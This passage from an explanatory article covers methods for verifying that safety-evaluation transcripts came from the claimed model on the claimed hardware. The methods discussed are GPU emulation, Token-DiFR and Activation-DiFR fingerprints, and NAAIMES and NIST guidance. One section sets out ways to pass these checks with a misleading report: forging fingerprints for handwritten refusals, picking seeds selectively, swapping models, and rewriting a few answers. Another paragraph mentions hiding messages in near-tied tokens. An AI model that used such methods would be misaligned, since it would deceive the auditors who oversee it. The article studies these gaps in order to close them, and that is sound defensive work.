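- stored tables of the GPU's own approximations for functions such as exponentials, one of which takes up 4 GB
- a copy of the order in which the attention kernel works through the text

The emulator reproduced a complete pass through all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B on an A100, with prompts of 32 and 250 tokens. Tests of single layers matched on the L40S and, for most input lengths, on the H100. With 100 tokens on the H100, 37.9% of one operation's outputs differed because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. This switch can happen with texts shorter than 250 tokens, and harmful requests and refusals are often that short. The mismatch could therefore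 affect much of a typical refusal test, although Cankaya calls it an edge case.

The paper estimates that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 conversations a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Even with an allowance for a tenfold slowdown from emulation, the estimate assumes that each processor works about 600 times as fast as *Hawkeye* did on the M4 Pro. A server processor has many more cores, but most of the speedup would have to come from better software.

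If the developer and auditor agree on software beforehand, they may not need an emulator. Kernels such as ReproFuse give identical results for most of a model's arithmetic on several GPU generations, although they don't help check records that already exist.

### Testing whether recorded tokens are plausible

Another approach is to accept small differences and check whether rounding could explain them. Karvonen and colleagues call their version Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". Like SGLang's deterministic mode, vLLM samples by adding seeded noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same noise, so only the scores can differ between the original run and the auditor's.

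Suppose the auditor's totals for the first token of an answer are 20.30 for "I" and 20.25 for "Sure", and the developer's record has "Sure". The recorded token is 0.05 behind, which is less than the median BF16 shift of 0.063 nats between GPUs, so rounding could easily have reversed the order. If the recorded token had a total of 15, it would be 5.3 behind, far too much for rounding to explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

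Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens of ordinary chat per setup. The auditor's copy always ran on an H200 GPU, while the honest runs used one or four H200s or A100s. The faulty runs used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, the wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The researchers allowed the check to wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

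For the two smaller models, using a different GPU made almost no difference. The check needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed almost perfectly, and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to do the same for an 8-bit cache. A safety test with 500 answers of 300 tokens each has 150,000 tokens, which is more than enough.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault when both sides used the same H200 setup. When the honest runs included A100s, the normal variation grew. The average gap was then no longer a reliable sign of the change in temperature, and it missed a simulated bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the top two. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored good detection of both.

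The auditor also has to decide how much variation to accept as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's library produced gaps as large as those from an 8-bit cache. The researchers left the library out of the main comparison because accepting that much variation would have meant accepting a quantized cache too.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens but more help from the developer. While the model runs, the developer uses a random formula, shared with the auditor, to compress thousands of activation values into a few numbers, and saves these as a fingerprint. The auditor computes a fingerprint the same way and measures the distance between the two. The table shows how many bytes per token the developer would have to save for the auditor to detect an 8-bit cache from 32 tokens.

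| Detection quality (AUROC, at most 1% false alarms) | Llama-3.1-8B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, developer on A100, auditor on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 1.438 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 | 0.281 | 7.25 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 30 |

For the larger model, using a different GPU multiplied the data needed by 9 at the lowest quality and by 80 at the highest. Even at 30 bytes per token, an evaluation of 150,000 tokens needs only 4.5 MB. All these tests compared NVIDIA GPUs, so the tolerance would need to be calibrated separately for an AMD chip or a TPU.

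Cankaya objects that any tolerance leaves room to cheat, for example by hiding messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens. Karvonen and colleagues answer that real services mix GPUs, kernels and engines, so auditors will have to tolerate some variation. Hidden messages matter for monitoring a hostile data center but much less for a safety evaluation, where the auditor mainly wants to know whether the claimed model wrote the answers. A tolerance-based check seems sufficient for that.

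### Ways to pass the check with a misleading report

Fingerprints alone don't prove that a model generated an answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model, and save valid fingerprints. A developer could use this method in a safety test to replace a harmful answer with a handwritten refusal. Token-DiFR makes this harder. If the model begins a refusal only 1% of the time, an assigned seed would lead to one only about once in a hundred attempts.

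A developer who can choose the seed could try a hundred and report only one that produced a refusal, and every token in that record would be genuine. The auditor should therefore assign the seeds, and also fix the list of prompts in advance so that the developer can't leave out bad results. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) needs no seed, but a hosting company could run the correct model only for temperature-0 requests and a different model for the rest.

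Averages can also hide a few altered answers, so the auditor should look for large gaps in each answer separately. If a developer rewrote 5 of 500 answers, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 33% chance of missing all five. Replaying all 500 avoids this and takes little GPU time.

All of these checks require the model's weights, so outsiders can apply them to open-weight models but not to closed ones unless the developer gives them access. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a secret model produced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a proof system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or more than nine days for a 300-token answer.

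### What official guidance asks for

According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results are valid both within the test and outside it (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3). NAAIMES is an international AI measurement network that includes nine countries and the EU, and its document is guidance for outside evaluators.

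The document describes external validity as whether "results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions". Under this definition, testing a product on an H100 when it runs on TPUs would require some evidence that results on the two platforms agree. For comparability, the document recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way, but it allows the settings for generating answers to vary with the purpose of the test. Its examples of these settings are the prompt format and "inference settings", which could include the engine and the chip, though the document doesn't name either.

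NAAIMES builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for comments on the draft in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

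Neither document focuses on tests in which a small shift could change a safety verdict. NIST limits its draft to automated benchmarks and expects to write guidelines for other evaluations later. NAAIMES mostly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal tests, agent tests and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

Government evaluators such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also publish little about the chips and engines they use, so a developer who wanted to reproduce one of their results would probably have to ask for those details.
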